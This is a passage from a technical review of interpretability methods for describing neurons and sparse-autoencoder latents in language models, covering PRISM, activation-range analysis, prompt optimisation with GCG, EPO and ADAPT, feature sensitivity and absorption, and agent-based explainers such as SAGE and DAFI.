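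The most direct comparison would be with MaxAct, which uses PRISM's labelling prompt but gives it the five excerpts, out of 10,000, that activate the feature most strongly. On Llama neurons, MaxAct scored 0.54, about the same as PRISM's average label. MaxAct's published figures for GPT-2 XL are identical to those for GPT-2 Small, including a positive MAD for 11.86% of features. That percentage matches 7 of 59 features but is impossible with GPT-2 XL's 60 neurons, so the GPT-2 XL entry is probably a copying error.

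### Why the best label does so much better than the average

Taking the best of five labels raises the score even when the labels are meaningless. Kopf and colleagues measured this effect on GPT-2 XL with two randomisation checks. In the first, they drew sentences at random, shuffled them into clusters and had the language model label each cluster. In the second, they kept the real labels but assigned them to the wrong neurons.

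| GPT-2 XL neurons | Average of five labels | Best of five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Labels for random sentences | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The best of five shuffled labels scores 0.65, slightly above GPT-Explain's 0.64 for a single label written for the right neuron. The right baseline for PRISM's 0.85 is therefore 0.65, and the difference of 0.20 is good evidence that its labels contain information about GPT-2 XL's neurons. This difference is not a fair measure of PRISM's lead over GPT-Explain, which had only one attempt per neuron.

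The best label shows only that PRISM found at least one mode of a polysemantic feature, which a single-label method can also do. The other four labels matter more for mapping the feature, and their mean score can be calculated from the average and best scores. On GPT-2 XL, the average is 0.65 and the best is 0.85, so the other four have a mean of (5 × 0.65 − 0.85) / 4 = 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.49 for shuffled labels, so the extra labels on GPT-2 XL contain some information. The other four average 0.47 on Llama and 0.40 on Gemma Scope, so there is little sign that they describe further modes.

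Changing the number of clusters has a similar effect. When Kopf and colleagues tried one, three, five and ten clusters, more clusters improved the best label but worsened the average. They attribute this to smaller clusters isolating finer patterns but also splitting coherent ones. Part of the improvement in the best label must also come from having more labels to choose from.

The scores depend heavily on which language model writes the test texts. The best label's AUC on GPT-2 XL fell from 0.85 with Gemini to 0.71 with DeepSeek R1, 0.61 with Phi-4, and 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. With all three replacements, the best label still beat GPT-Explain, but the average label scored slightly below it. A low AUC can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the test texts are poor examples of it.

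### How much of the full range PRISM reaches

Kopf and colleagues present PRISM as an alternative to single labels, which limit researchers' ability to capture "the full range of behaviors" inside a model. PRISM covers a wider range of a feature's activating texts than the top twenty examples do, but it could still miss several modes.

PRISM's sample misses a mode if at least 1% of the corpus activates the feature more strongly than the mode's peak. If the invented dataset had contained 1,200 tide tables with activations above 6, the top 1,000 would all have been tide tables again. PRISM can also miss rare modes within the top 1%, because it samples only some of those excerpts. In the corpus of 10 million excerpts, it would take one in a hundred of them, so a mode with 50 excerpts in the top 1% would have about a 60% chance of contributing none.

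PRISM groups the sampled excerpts into five clusters, so if a feature has eight modes in the sample, at least two must share a cluster. The language model receives only the 20 excerpts from each cluster that activate the feature most strongly. Clusters average 200 excerpts, so a weaker mode can be left out, just as it can from an ordinary list of top-activating examples. *SPICE*, a 2026 method for image networks, also criticises earlier work for fixing the number of clusters in advance.

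Finally, PRISM cannot find a mode that has no texts in its corpus.

The researchers accept that a fixed number of clusters cannot guarantee that the labels capture all of a feature's concepts, or even the most important ones, and that relying on one corpus can hide patterns that are rare or absent in it. They offer two analyses of the choice of the top 1%.

In the first test, Kopf and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-2 XL with excerpts from other parts of the activation range. Sampling from the whole top quarter gave a best-label AUC of 0.85, the same as sampling from the top 1%. The bottom quarter gave 0.69, and the two middle quarters fell in between. They conclude that stronger activation goes with better labels.

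The lower ranges may still contain something new, because AUC rewards a label only if its texts activate the feature more than the controls do. A label that correctly describes texts from the bottom quarter should produce texts with low activations, so it should score below 0.5. The test would have to measure whether the activations of these texts fall in the range the label came from. The result for the top quarter is more useful, because it suggests that PRISM could sample far more widely without scoring lower on its own measure.

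The second analysis compared each neuron's activation at the 99th percentile with its maximum. The ratio was rarely very small, especially in early layers, so the sampled texts activate the neurons reasonably strongly. But if activation is still substantial at the cut-off, PRISM probably misses many activating texts just below it.

A wider sample need not add much computation, since the model has to process the corpus anyway. The whole procedure takes about nine minutes per feature on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, labelling all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take one A100 more than five years.

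### What different activation levels encode

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) finds that texts below the top percentile matter because they can be examples of different concepts, not just weaker examples of the same ones.

They started from datasets in which every text already has a category, such as AG-News, whose articles belong to World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. They recorded each neuron's activations separately for each category, and each category's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped curve. In the neurons that responded most strongly, these curves had different centres and overlapped little. The curves overlapped more in neurons with weaker responses and in early layers.

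In Llama-3.2-3B, neuron 1525 is mainly associated with Sci/Tech. Articles near the middle of its range were about microprocessors. Those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi hotspots. Those near the lower end were about genetically altered "marathon" racers and soldiers voting by email. Someone who read only the strongest examples would have seen the mixture and missed the neuron's most typical subject. Neuron 2587 has business news in the middle, more technology at the upper end and more world news at the lower end.

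These examples are suggestive, but there are only three for each point in the range. They would also fit a neuron that measures something changing gradually from world news to business news. Such a neuron has one continuous response, so it is not polysemantic in the sense used here.

The researchers also tested whether the ranges matter to the model's behaviour. If a category's activations have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its range is

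[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ],

which covers about 98.8% of a bell curve. They then tried to make the model fail on one category without affecting the others. One method set the chosen neurons to zero on every input. The other, *range masking*, set a neuron to zero only when its activation fell within the target category's range.

On AG-News, always zeroing the neurons and range masking both cut GPT-2's accuracy on the target category by about 85 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 15.5 points with zeroing and by 6.3 points with range masking. In Llama, accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points with zeroing and still fell by 48 points with range masking, so the ranges overlap considerably in that model. Two ranges with equal spreads are completely separate only if their means are more than 5σ apart.

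Range masking has an advantage even if the ranges are meaningless, because it changes fewer activations. The experiments also masked many neurons at once (50% of those in one layer of GPT-2 and 30% in Llama), so they show a combined effect and can't confirm what any single neuron encodes.

PRISM can discover concepts that nobody listed beforehand, but it samples only the top of the activation range. Haider and colleagues' range analysis covers the whole range, but only for categories that the dataset's creators chose. Running PRISM's clustering separately on each band of activation could uncover unlisted concepts across the whole range.

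An archive search could do something similar by using activation band and topic as two axes of the descriptor. Activation would no longer work as the score, because it would only push each text to the top of its band. The search could score texts by fluency instead, so that each cell would hold the most natural text found for that topic and activation level. For neuron 1525, the archive would have cells for both microprocessors and Wi-Fi pricing plans.

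## Optimised prompts for features of Gemma 2 2B

A program that writes its own texts could find modes missing from PRISM's corpus. It repeatedly changes a starting prompt to raise the feature's activation, much as the image methods adjusted pixels. Several such methods have now been systematically tested on SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B.

### Choosing which token to swap

An image is a list of numbers, and each number can change by a tiny amount. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the standard update:

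x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

The gradient ∂f/∂x gives how fast the activation rises with each pixel value, and η sets the size of the step. Text can't be changed in small steps like this. A program can instead optimise the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model, but *Fluent dreaming for language models* notes that the activation can be low once the optimised embeddings are replaced with the nearest real tokens.

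Trying every swap would take too long. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a ten-token prompt has about 2.6 million neighbours that differ from it by one token. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to get round chatbots' safety training, uses the gradient to decide which neighbours to try. If e(a) is the embedding of the current token, e(b) that of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the activation at that position, then

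change in f ≈ (e(b) − e(a)) · g

One backward pass through the model gives g at every position, which is enough to estimate the effects of all 2.6 million swaps. GCG shortlists the tokens with the best estimates at each position, picks some of these swaps at random, runs the model on the resulting prompts, and keeps the best prompt. Then it repeats these steps.

The formula is a straight-line approximation, which works well for small changes, but swapping a token is a large change. *ADAPT* measured the resulting noise on 50 latents. Swaps that raised the activation came almost evenly from the whole shortlist, so a swap with a better estimate was hardly more likely to help. However, the biggest improvements came disproportionately from the top of the list. *ADAPT* also drew swaps from the model's next-token predictions, and many of the helpful ones had poor gradient estimates. Most of the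 tokens with the worst estimates were punctuation and formatting.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG usually produces gibberish. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the 2024 method from *Fluent dreaming for language models*, subtracts a penalty for this:

L(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t)

Here H(t) is the average cross-entropy of the prompt's tokens, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, and λ sets the penalty for disfluency. The best λ varies from feature to feature, so EPO keeps eight prompts at once, each in a slot with its own λ, from 0.1 to 10. In each of 300 rounds, it makes 32 altered copies of every prompt using gradient-guided token swaps. It then fills each slot with the candidate that scores best under that slot's λ. The final prompts range from fluent ones that activate the feature weakly to garbled ones that activate it strongly.

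Every 30 rounds, EPO also picks a λ at random, keeps the one prompt that scores best under it, and deletes the rest. This helps the search escape from dead ends, but all the prompts then descend from one recent prompt. This shows in the results for a neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, where eight of the 12 reported prompts are versions of one sentence about a hit on TV and streaming. These versions open with "Theatre", "Museum" or "Underground" and differ little after that. The three least fluent prompts are versions of a single garbled string about American TV networks.

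Separate runs differed much more. On a neuron in layer 10, 60 runs from different random starts reached maximum activations between 2.4 and 10.2. Nearly all the prompts above 5 contained some phrase for introducing an example, such as "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" or the misspelling "exmaple". Finding that misspelling in a dataset would have meant scanning a lot of text. Many other prompts produced activations up to about 5, and the researchers acknowledge that they neglected these in their analysis. The runs may therefore have reached several weaker modes that nobody sorted or labelled.

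### How ADAPT keeps its groups apart

*ADAPT* reports that GCG's results depended heavily on the starting prompt and that the search often got stuck. It introduces a three-stage method to address both problems.

1. **Several starts.** A beam search builds prompts one token at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. ADAPT runs three of these separately, beginning from single tokens and keeping 30 prompts in each. New tokens come from the model's own predictions and can go at the end or in the middle. The middle matters because ADAPT reads the activation at the last token. For a latent that responds only to "foo", a search that could only append would end up with "foo foo foo" and never improve the words before it.
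2. **Mutation.** In each of 25 rounds, ADAPT alters its prompts with either gradient-guided swaps or swaps drawn from the model's predictions, with equal probability. The second kind needs no backward pass and can find good tokens that the gradient underrates.
3. **Selection by group.** Every prompt belongs to the group of the beam search it came from. Each group has two guaranteed places for its own best prompts, which no other group can take. The remaining places go to the candidates that most improve on their own group's previous best, up to a limit per group.

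Candidates for the open places are ranked by improvement, so one that raises a weak group from 3 to 5 ranks ahead of one that raises a strong group from 10 to 11. This is closer to an archive, where each input competes only within its own cell, than to EPO's selection, where one prompt's descendants can take every place.

ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, but its weight is small at first and rises along an S-shaped curve to a maximum of 3, so it has little influence on the early search.

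### The test on 486 latents

The researchers took 81 latents from each of six layers. To get a varied sample, they sorted latents into low, medium and high on three properties, which gives a 3 × 3 × 3 grid of 27 combinations:

- *Density* is the share of all tokens in a dataset on which the latent is active.
- *Locality* is the latent's highest activation in a text divided by the sum of its activations there, averaged over its strongest examples. It is near 1 if a single token accounts for nearly everything.
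- *Diversity* is the number of different tokens at which the strongest examples peak, divided by the number of examples.

For instance, a latent for semicolons would have high locality and low diversity. The grid only selects latents and doesn't sort the prompts found for them.

Two measures compare a prompt with the latent's strongest dataset examples. The *activation ratio* is the prompt's activation divided by the top example's. The *activation rank* is the place the prompt would take among the top 15 examples after removing duplicates, from 1 (above all of them) to 16 (below all of them). If the top example reaches 40 and the fifteenth reaches 25, a prompt at 50 has ratio 1.25 and rank 1, and a prompt at 20 has ratio 0.5 and rank 16.

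ADAPT found a stronger prompt than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST, which uses beam search alone, on 84.0%. Of the three other methods, GCG did best in early layers and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. GCG and BEAST often failed on different latents, which helps explain why combining the two approaches worked.

GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of the latents, but this result is little evidence about the value of EPO's fluency penalty. The researchers scored only raw activation, which EPO is designed to trade for fluency. They also ran GCG on six independent prompts and took the best result, whereas EPO used its budget on variations of one prompt.

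Both measures also penalise a search for finding a feature's weaker modes, which a mapper would most like to find. The invented feature's top 15 examples are all tide tables. A bread recipe with an activation of 6 reveals another mode, but it has a ratio of 0.6 and the worst possible rank, so the search that found it would appear to have failed.

### How much the start matters

To test how much GCG depends on its starting point, the researchers chose 50 latents, mostly difficult ones, from the last three layers. They ran GCG three times from a prompt generated by a language model and three times from a string of random tokens. The generated prompt led to the higher activation in 62% of comparisons. Runs from the same prompt also reached very different activations, with a median spread of 20% of the top dataset activation.

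These two prompts had the best and worst average results of the six in the main test, so the 62% doesn't show how generated and random starts compare in general. The spread between identical starts is more informative for mapping, because it means one run doesn't reliably show what a search can reach.

### Did fluency make prompts easier to understand?

A fluency penalty could help by steering the search away from dead ends or by making the results easier to interpret. *ADAPT* tested both possibilities by adding the penalty to GCG.

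It did not help the search. The researchers tried weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on the same difficult latents, and the higher weights produced lower activations.

For the second question, three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts that GCG, GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and ADAPT produced for 60 latents. They read an explanation of each latent and its strongest dataset examples, then scored each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the examples). The penalty made no significant difference to the scores, and ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than the others. For plain GCG, activation and rating had a correlation of 0.645, and prompts that activated a latent more strongly than any dataset example were overwhelmingly understandable, even without a constraint on fluency.

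This is good evidence that gibberish can reveal what a latent responds to, at least near the top of its activation range. It doesn't show that fluency is useless in EPO, which offers a choice of several penalty weights, or in ADAPT, since the raters saw no prompts that ADAPT produced without its own penalty. Prompts also score higher when they match known examples, so one from a real but undocumented mode could score 1 because it seems unrelated to the examples the rater sees.

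### ContextBench: the same methods under a fluency limit

*ContextBench* counts only reasonably fluent prompts, and the ranking of the older methods reverses. Of its 715 tasks, 205 ask for text that strongly activates an SAE latent. For each latent, the researchers compared the strongest prompts whose cross-entropy was between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes prompts that just repeat a word, which are easy to predict but aren't natural text. On the 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B, EPO beat GCG 92.4% of the time.

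The argument for the limit is that fluent inputs are more likely to appear in real use and to represent a general pattern. Cross-entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with people's fluency ratings on a sample. The upper limit of 9 is generous, though, as it equals a perplexity of about 8,100. *Fluent dreaming for language models* reports an average cross-entropy of 3.7 for short extracts from ordinary text, measured with Pythia-12B, and treats anything below about 6, a perplexity of 400, as within the normal range.

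*ContextBench* also introduces two extensions of EPO for cases where improving a prompt requires changing several tokens together. EPO-Assist periodically gives the current prompts to GPT-4o and adds the variations it writes to the population. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a few random ones, and has another language model fill in the rest.

EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents and the strongest corpus examples on 96.9%. Its prompts produced activations averaging 3.8 times the corpus maximum, although a few latents with ratios above 20 raise that average. GPT-4o on its own wrote fluent text from a description of each latent and its top examples, but without access to the activations it averaged only 0.45 times the maximum.

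One latent's corpus examples were mostly about recent celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another latent had a misleading published description, and the optimised prompts showed that it responded mostly to the number 1. The search widened a known mode of the first latent and corrected the label of the second, but neither result shows that a latent has a second, unrelated mode.

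### Separate groups are not yet separate modes

EPO's prompts vary in fluency, but they can all be about the same hit on TV. ADAPT's groups start from different places and remain separate, so they provide independent examples of what activates a latent. If three unrelated starts all lead to magnets, the topic is probably not an accident of one search.

However, nothing pushes the groups towards different subjects. Suppose 80% of starts for the invented feature end at tide tables. All three independent groups would then end there about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the researcher would have three good examples of one mode. The beam searches make this more likely because they keep the prompts that already activate the feature most. An archive would also reserve places for prompts about recipes.

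*Fluent dreaming for language models* suggests a different way to encourage variety: looking for prompts that activate a feature through different parts of the network's earlier layers. The DUNE-based descriptor from the section on image networks would do this.

Neither EPO nor ADAPT measures how many modes it has found. A researcher could start with the 60 EPO runs, which are separate draws from the same procedure because they have independent random starts, unlike the prompts within one run. The researcher could take the final prompt of each run, group those that reach the threshold by kind, and use the Good–Turing method to estimate the chance that the next successful run reveals a new kind. The estimate would not cover modes that EPO never reaches.

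### A real mode or an input the model would never meet?

Suppose a search finds a string of fragments that activates a latent twice as strongly as any text in the corpus. The string is in the latent's activation set by definition, but it is harder to decide whether it belongs to a mode worth mapping.

The main reason for doubt is interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how an optimiser can exploit the small overlaps between concepts stored in superposition. If concept i is present at strength aᵢ and its direction overlaps the latent's by εᵢ, the unwanted contribution is

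Σ aᵢ εᵢ

A hundred unrelated concepts, each with a strength of 1 and an overlap of 0.1, add up to 10. That total would match a strong example of the latent's real concept, even though the real concept is absent. This rarely happens in ordinary text, because few concepts are present at once and positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, but an optimiser can select concepts with positive overlaps.

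In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that inputs designed to cause errors activated many overlapping concepts at once. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training networks to resist attacks reduced their superposition. Gorton and Lewis found indirect support for these results in an image network but did not test text.

A network can also process optimised inputs differently from natural ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, deliberately built an image network in which a unit responds to feathers in photographs but its optimised picture shows a doughnut. The network's accuracy on photographs fell by less than half a percentage point. They also found that in ordinary networks, optimised pictures and photographs activate largely different intermediate units. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural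 language processing*, found something similar for text when they compared human and machine-made prompts for the same factual questions in two small language models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the sets of active units overlapped by 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type, but by only 13 to 26 for prompts of different types.

Strings that look meaningless to people can still carry meaning for a model. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used two models to turn short passages into unreadable strings, then asked five other models questions about them. These models answered 80% correctly, compared with 98% for the original passages and 54% for passages with shuffled words and added symbols. Because the strings worked on other models, their meaning is unlikely to be an accident of one model's weights. But the search selected strings that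 preserved a known meaning, so the result doesn't show that a string selected only for high activation has any meaning.

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec et al., 2024) analysed machine-generated ten-token prompts, each of which made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. In 73% of cases, the researchers could delete at least one token without changing the output. Some of the remaining tokens were filler that many unrelated tokens could replace, and others were keywords loosely related to the continuation. The last token mattered most and usually led naturally into the continuation. Some of the same effects appeared with ordinary sentences, so much of what makes these prompts look strange may be filler around a few intelligible tokens.

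The two views are easier to reconcile for strong activations than for weak ones. *ADAPT* notes that interference matters most for prompts with low activations, and its raters found the most strongly activating prompts the clearest. Gibberish prompts therefore seem fairly reliable for finding what activates a latent *most*. But a map must also include the weaker modes, and at those lower activations a sum of small overlaps can produce the same value as a real mode.

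Deleting or replacing tokens one at a time gives a first indication of why a prompt activates a latent. If one or two tokens account for most of the activation, as "exmaple" probably does, the prompt contains a pattern that a researcher can name. If every token contributes a little, interference is more plausible, although a latent for French text would behave the same way. A researcher can then describe the suspected pattern, write new, natural texts that contain it, and check whether they also activate the latent.

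## Testing a feature on newly written text

A feature that activates strongly on one text may not activate on similar texts. The direct test is to write similar texts and run them through the model. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) did this for thousands of SAE latents. Most latents usually activated on the new texts, but some with clear meanings stayed at zero on texts that people could hardly tell apart from the known examples.

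### Feature sensitivity

A latent's *sensitivity* is the probability that it activates on a text similar to its activating examples. Tian and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 passages that activate the latent. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are random draws that favour higher activations. Each passage keeps only ten tokens on either side of the activating one.
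2. Show these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new ones that share what the examples have in common and vary in the same ways.
3. Run the model on ten new passages.
4. Divide the number that activate the latent by ten.

GPT-4.1-mini never receives a label for the latent. If it wrote passages from a label and they didn't activate the latent, the label could be the reason. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents. Neuronpedia's label for one latent was about web development instructions, but texts written from that label did not activate it. The latent responds to the programming language Dart.

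The main test used an SAE with about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 passed two filters. Each had to activate on at least 15 passages in the 2 million tokens, and on at least 90% of its passages after they were shortened. The second filter matters because a latent that needs a long context would fail on any short passage, however similar. Together the filters removed almost 80% of the sample, including the rare latents and many that depend on context, so the results describe simpler and more common latents.

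An automated test rated 1,347 of the remaining latents as highly interpretable. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. Sensitivity estimates from ten passages are rough. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 are probably more sensitive than they scored. Chance is unlikely to explain scores of 0.2 or less. Eight latents scored zero, but three of them may have done so because the new passages opened with the triggering words, with no text before them.

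Bad imitations by GPT-4.1-mini clearly don't account for most of the failures to activate a latent, though the groups compared were small. Annotators compared 102 passages with known examples, without being told where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the 62 new passages that had failed to activate a latent as "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83% of the genuine activating passages. They called only one of the 62 unrelated. Some rule that people don't notice may determine when the latent activates, but a person's description of the mode would still include texts that don't activate it.

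A latent can have high sensitivity and still have several modes. For the invented feature, the 15 passages would be ten tide tables and five others, almost certainly including recipes or printer errors. If GPT-4.1-mini imitated each kind well, every new passage would activate the feature, and the feature would get a perfect sensitivity score despite having three unrelated modes.

### How absorption makes gaps

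One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, introduced in the first section with the latent for words beginning with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trace it to the SAE's training objective. It arises when one concept always comes with another, as the word "short" always comes with the property of starting with S.

Suppose the model represents these two concepts as perpendicular directions of length 1, s for "starts with S" and w for "short". On the word "short", the activations are h = s + w. An SAE can reconstruct this in two ways:

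| | S latent | "short" latent | Direction of the "short" latent | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 1 | w | 2λ |
| Absorbed | 0 | √2 | (s + w)/√2 | 1.41λ |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower loss, so training favours it. Other words beginning with S still activate the S latent, so it ends up responding to words that start with S, except "short".

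Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial concepts and an SAE with four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. The researchers then made the second concept occur only alongside the first. The first concept's latent stopped activating whenever the second concept was present, and the second concept's latent took on part of the first concept's direction.

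The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. The "short" latent points only about a fifth as much along the "starts with S" direction as the S latent does, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Setting it to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before zeroing it. The model therefore still represents the first letter of "short", but someone watching only the S latent would miss it.

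Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active latents. When few latents were active, the first-letter latents rarely activated on words that didn't start with their letter, but they missed many that did. Having more active latents reduced the misses but increased the wrong activations. An SAE's designer can therefore adjust this number to reduce either gaps inside a mode or responses outside it, but not to remove both.

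### Wider autoencoders and lower sensitivity

Tian and colleagues found that wider SAEs have lower sensitivity, as would be expected if they have more absorption. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often latents activate, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested. The filters removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, so the averages cover differently selected groups of latents, but other cut-offs for the second filter gave the same trend. Tian and colleagues did not measure how much of the decline comes from absorption.

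Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, point to a different cause in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest latents on each input. A small change in wording can push a latent out of the top k because another latent now ranks above it, even if its own value has barely changed. They trained SAEs for GPT-2 at three widths and three values of k, then checked whether latents that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For the rarer latents, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. The averages for the three widths differed by only 1.9 percentage points. At the largest width and k, latents closest to the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

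The two studies disagree about active latents. Tian and colleagues found that, at a given width, having more of them went with *higher* sensitivity. Differences in method could explain this. Most of Tian and colleagues' evidence comes from SAEs in which each latent has its own threshold, so whether one latent is active doesn't depend on how strongly the others respond. Huang and colleagues averaged a text's activations over all its tokens before applying the SAE, which normally processes one token at a time, so it isn't clear whether their result would hold for ordinary token activations.

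### One elite does not speak for its cell

Gaps limit what an archive can show, whatever their cause. Suppose the cell for instructions about bread holds a recipe with an activation of 6.8. The recipe shows that one text in the cell activates the feature, but nearly all the others might activate it too, or hardly any.

After the search, a researcher can check whether an elite is typical of its cell by testing the feature on two sets of new texts. One set imitates the elite, as in Tian and colleagues' method, and the other consists of instructions about bread in general. If 18 of 20 imitations activate the feature but only 5 of 20 general texts do, the mode is real but narrower than the cell. This conclusion would be correct for the invented feature, which responds to recipes for rye bread. If only 2 of 20 imitations activate it, the elite is probably an exception, or the mode depends on some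 detail that the imitations lack. The archive should report both shares beside the elite's score, much as DeepHyperion reported the share of failing inputs in each cell.

### SAGE: several hypotheses, each with its own tests

Newly written texts can also help reveal what a feature responds to. An *agent* here is a program in which a language model proposes explanations, tests them and uses the results to decide what to try next.

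*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses newly written text to test explanations of SAE latents and similar features. GPT-5 reads a latent's ten strongest examples and writes four hypotheses about what activates it. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the latent, and the program measures the activation. GPT-5 then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, rewords it, or keeps it and tries a different test. This continues until GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or reached a limit on rounds. If it accepts several that don't overlap, the final explanation lists them all.

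The researchers tested 40 features in each of three models. The baseline was Neuronpedia's method, which writes one label from the examples without testing it, and which also used GPT-5 here. To measure *generative accuracy*, a language model wrote new sentences from each explanation. A sentence counted as a success if its activation exceeded half that of the strongest known example. These are the averages over the four layers tested:

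| Model | Neuronpedia | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 |

SAGE roughly doubled the success rate, though most sentences written from its explanations still failed on Qwen3-4B. Its explanations also improved a language model's predictions of activations on unseen text, but the average gain was only 0.02 to 0.12.

Many of the improvements come from narrowing a label. Neuronpedia described one Qwen3-4B feature as responding to English contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and concluded that the feature responds only to "can't". Another feature's label mentioned locks in multithreaded code, and SAGE found that the feature does not activate on sentences about door locks.

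Like the measures in the ADAPT test, generative accuracy penalises explanations that include weaker modes. For the invented feature, a sentence succeeds only if its activation is above 5. Sentences about printer errors never activate the feature above 3, so adding printer errors to an explanation about tides would lower the explanation's score.

### NeuronScope: splitting an explanation into kinds

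*NeuronScope* splits a neuron's behavior into separate conditions before refining any explanation. GPT-4o fully describes the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, then breaks the description into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol # in Python comments". An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group similar conditions. GPT-4o then refines one explanation per group for up to five rounds, writing eight candidates in each round and keeping the best.

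A second language model uses each candidate explanation to predict the neuron's activations on unseen texts. The candidate's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. NeuronScope tests explanations only on existing texts, whereas SAGE writes new ones.

The experiments covered 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The only baseline with numerical results was NeuronScope without its refinement step. Refinement raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.60 to 0.66 in layer 5 of Gemma. Some of that gain may come simply from choosing among up to 40 candidates, as with PRISM's best label.

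NeuronScope found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 kinds per neuron in Llama and 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models. These kinds can overlap, so the averages are not counts of unrelated modes. For one Llama neuron, the three explanations were the town name "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world, which includes the other two.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent compares rival explanations of a feature by writing, for each explanation, 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. For one feature in Gemma, the explanation "coding snippets and equations" nearly tied with one about medical research terms, so the agent flagged the feature as polysemantic. A tie can also mean that the explanations are equally bad, so the activations need checking too. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined explanation beat the original for 64%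 to 83% of features, depending on the language model. But the agent could write up to four refined explanations. If it wrote four, and they were all exactly as good as the original, one of them would still come first 80% of the time by chance.

### DAFI: testing both ends of a feature

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that explains both what activates a latent and what the latent does. It keeps one hypothesis about the inputs that activate the latent, one about the words that become more likely when the researchers amplify it, and one about how those inputs and words are connected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro revises whichever hypothesis fails its test, for up to ten rounds.

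To test the first hypothesis, the language model writes texts that should activate the latent and closely related texts that should not. If a is the share of the first group that activate it and b is the share of the second group that don't, then

Input score = 2ab / (a + b).

This score is high only if both shares are high. On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. They differed more in rejecting the related texts, where DAFI scored 91.2% and SAGE 72.8%. The comparison favours DAFI because its agent receives these scores as feedback and can return to its best round. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 94.0% on 25 latents with no budget limit, but used about 17 times as many tokens per latent.

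For 215 latents, DAFI found well-supported explanations of both what activates the latent and what it promotes, and in 71% of cases the two explanations differed in meaning. One latent responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. A map of activating inputs would show the response to tourism but not the promotion of destination names.

DAFI can also test every token in Gemma's vocabulary, one at a time, without a corpus. For one latent, Neuronpedia's 45 stored examples were mostly the English word "the". The scan found 22 other tokens, including "inthe" and Italian words for "in the", such as "nella". One resulting hypothesis, that the latent responds to Italian words of this type, got a perfect Input score even though it left out "the". The Input score checks whether the latent activates on texts the explanation covers and stays inactive on nearby texts, so it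 can't reveal a mode the explanation doesn't mention.

A second latent did not respond to any of the 255,994 tokens when each appeared alone. When the agent put "Despite" in front of them, 39 activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". Even a complete scan of one kind of input can therefore miss a response that needs one more word of context.

### Do agents beat a single pass?

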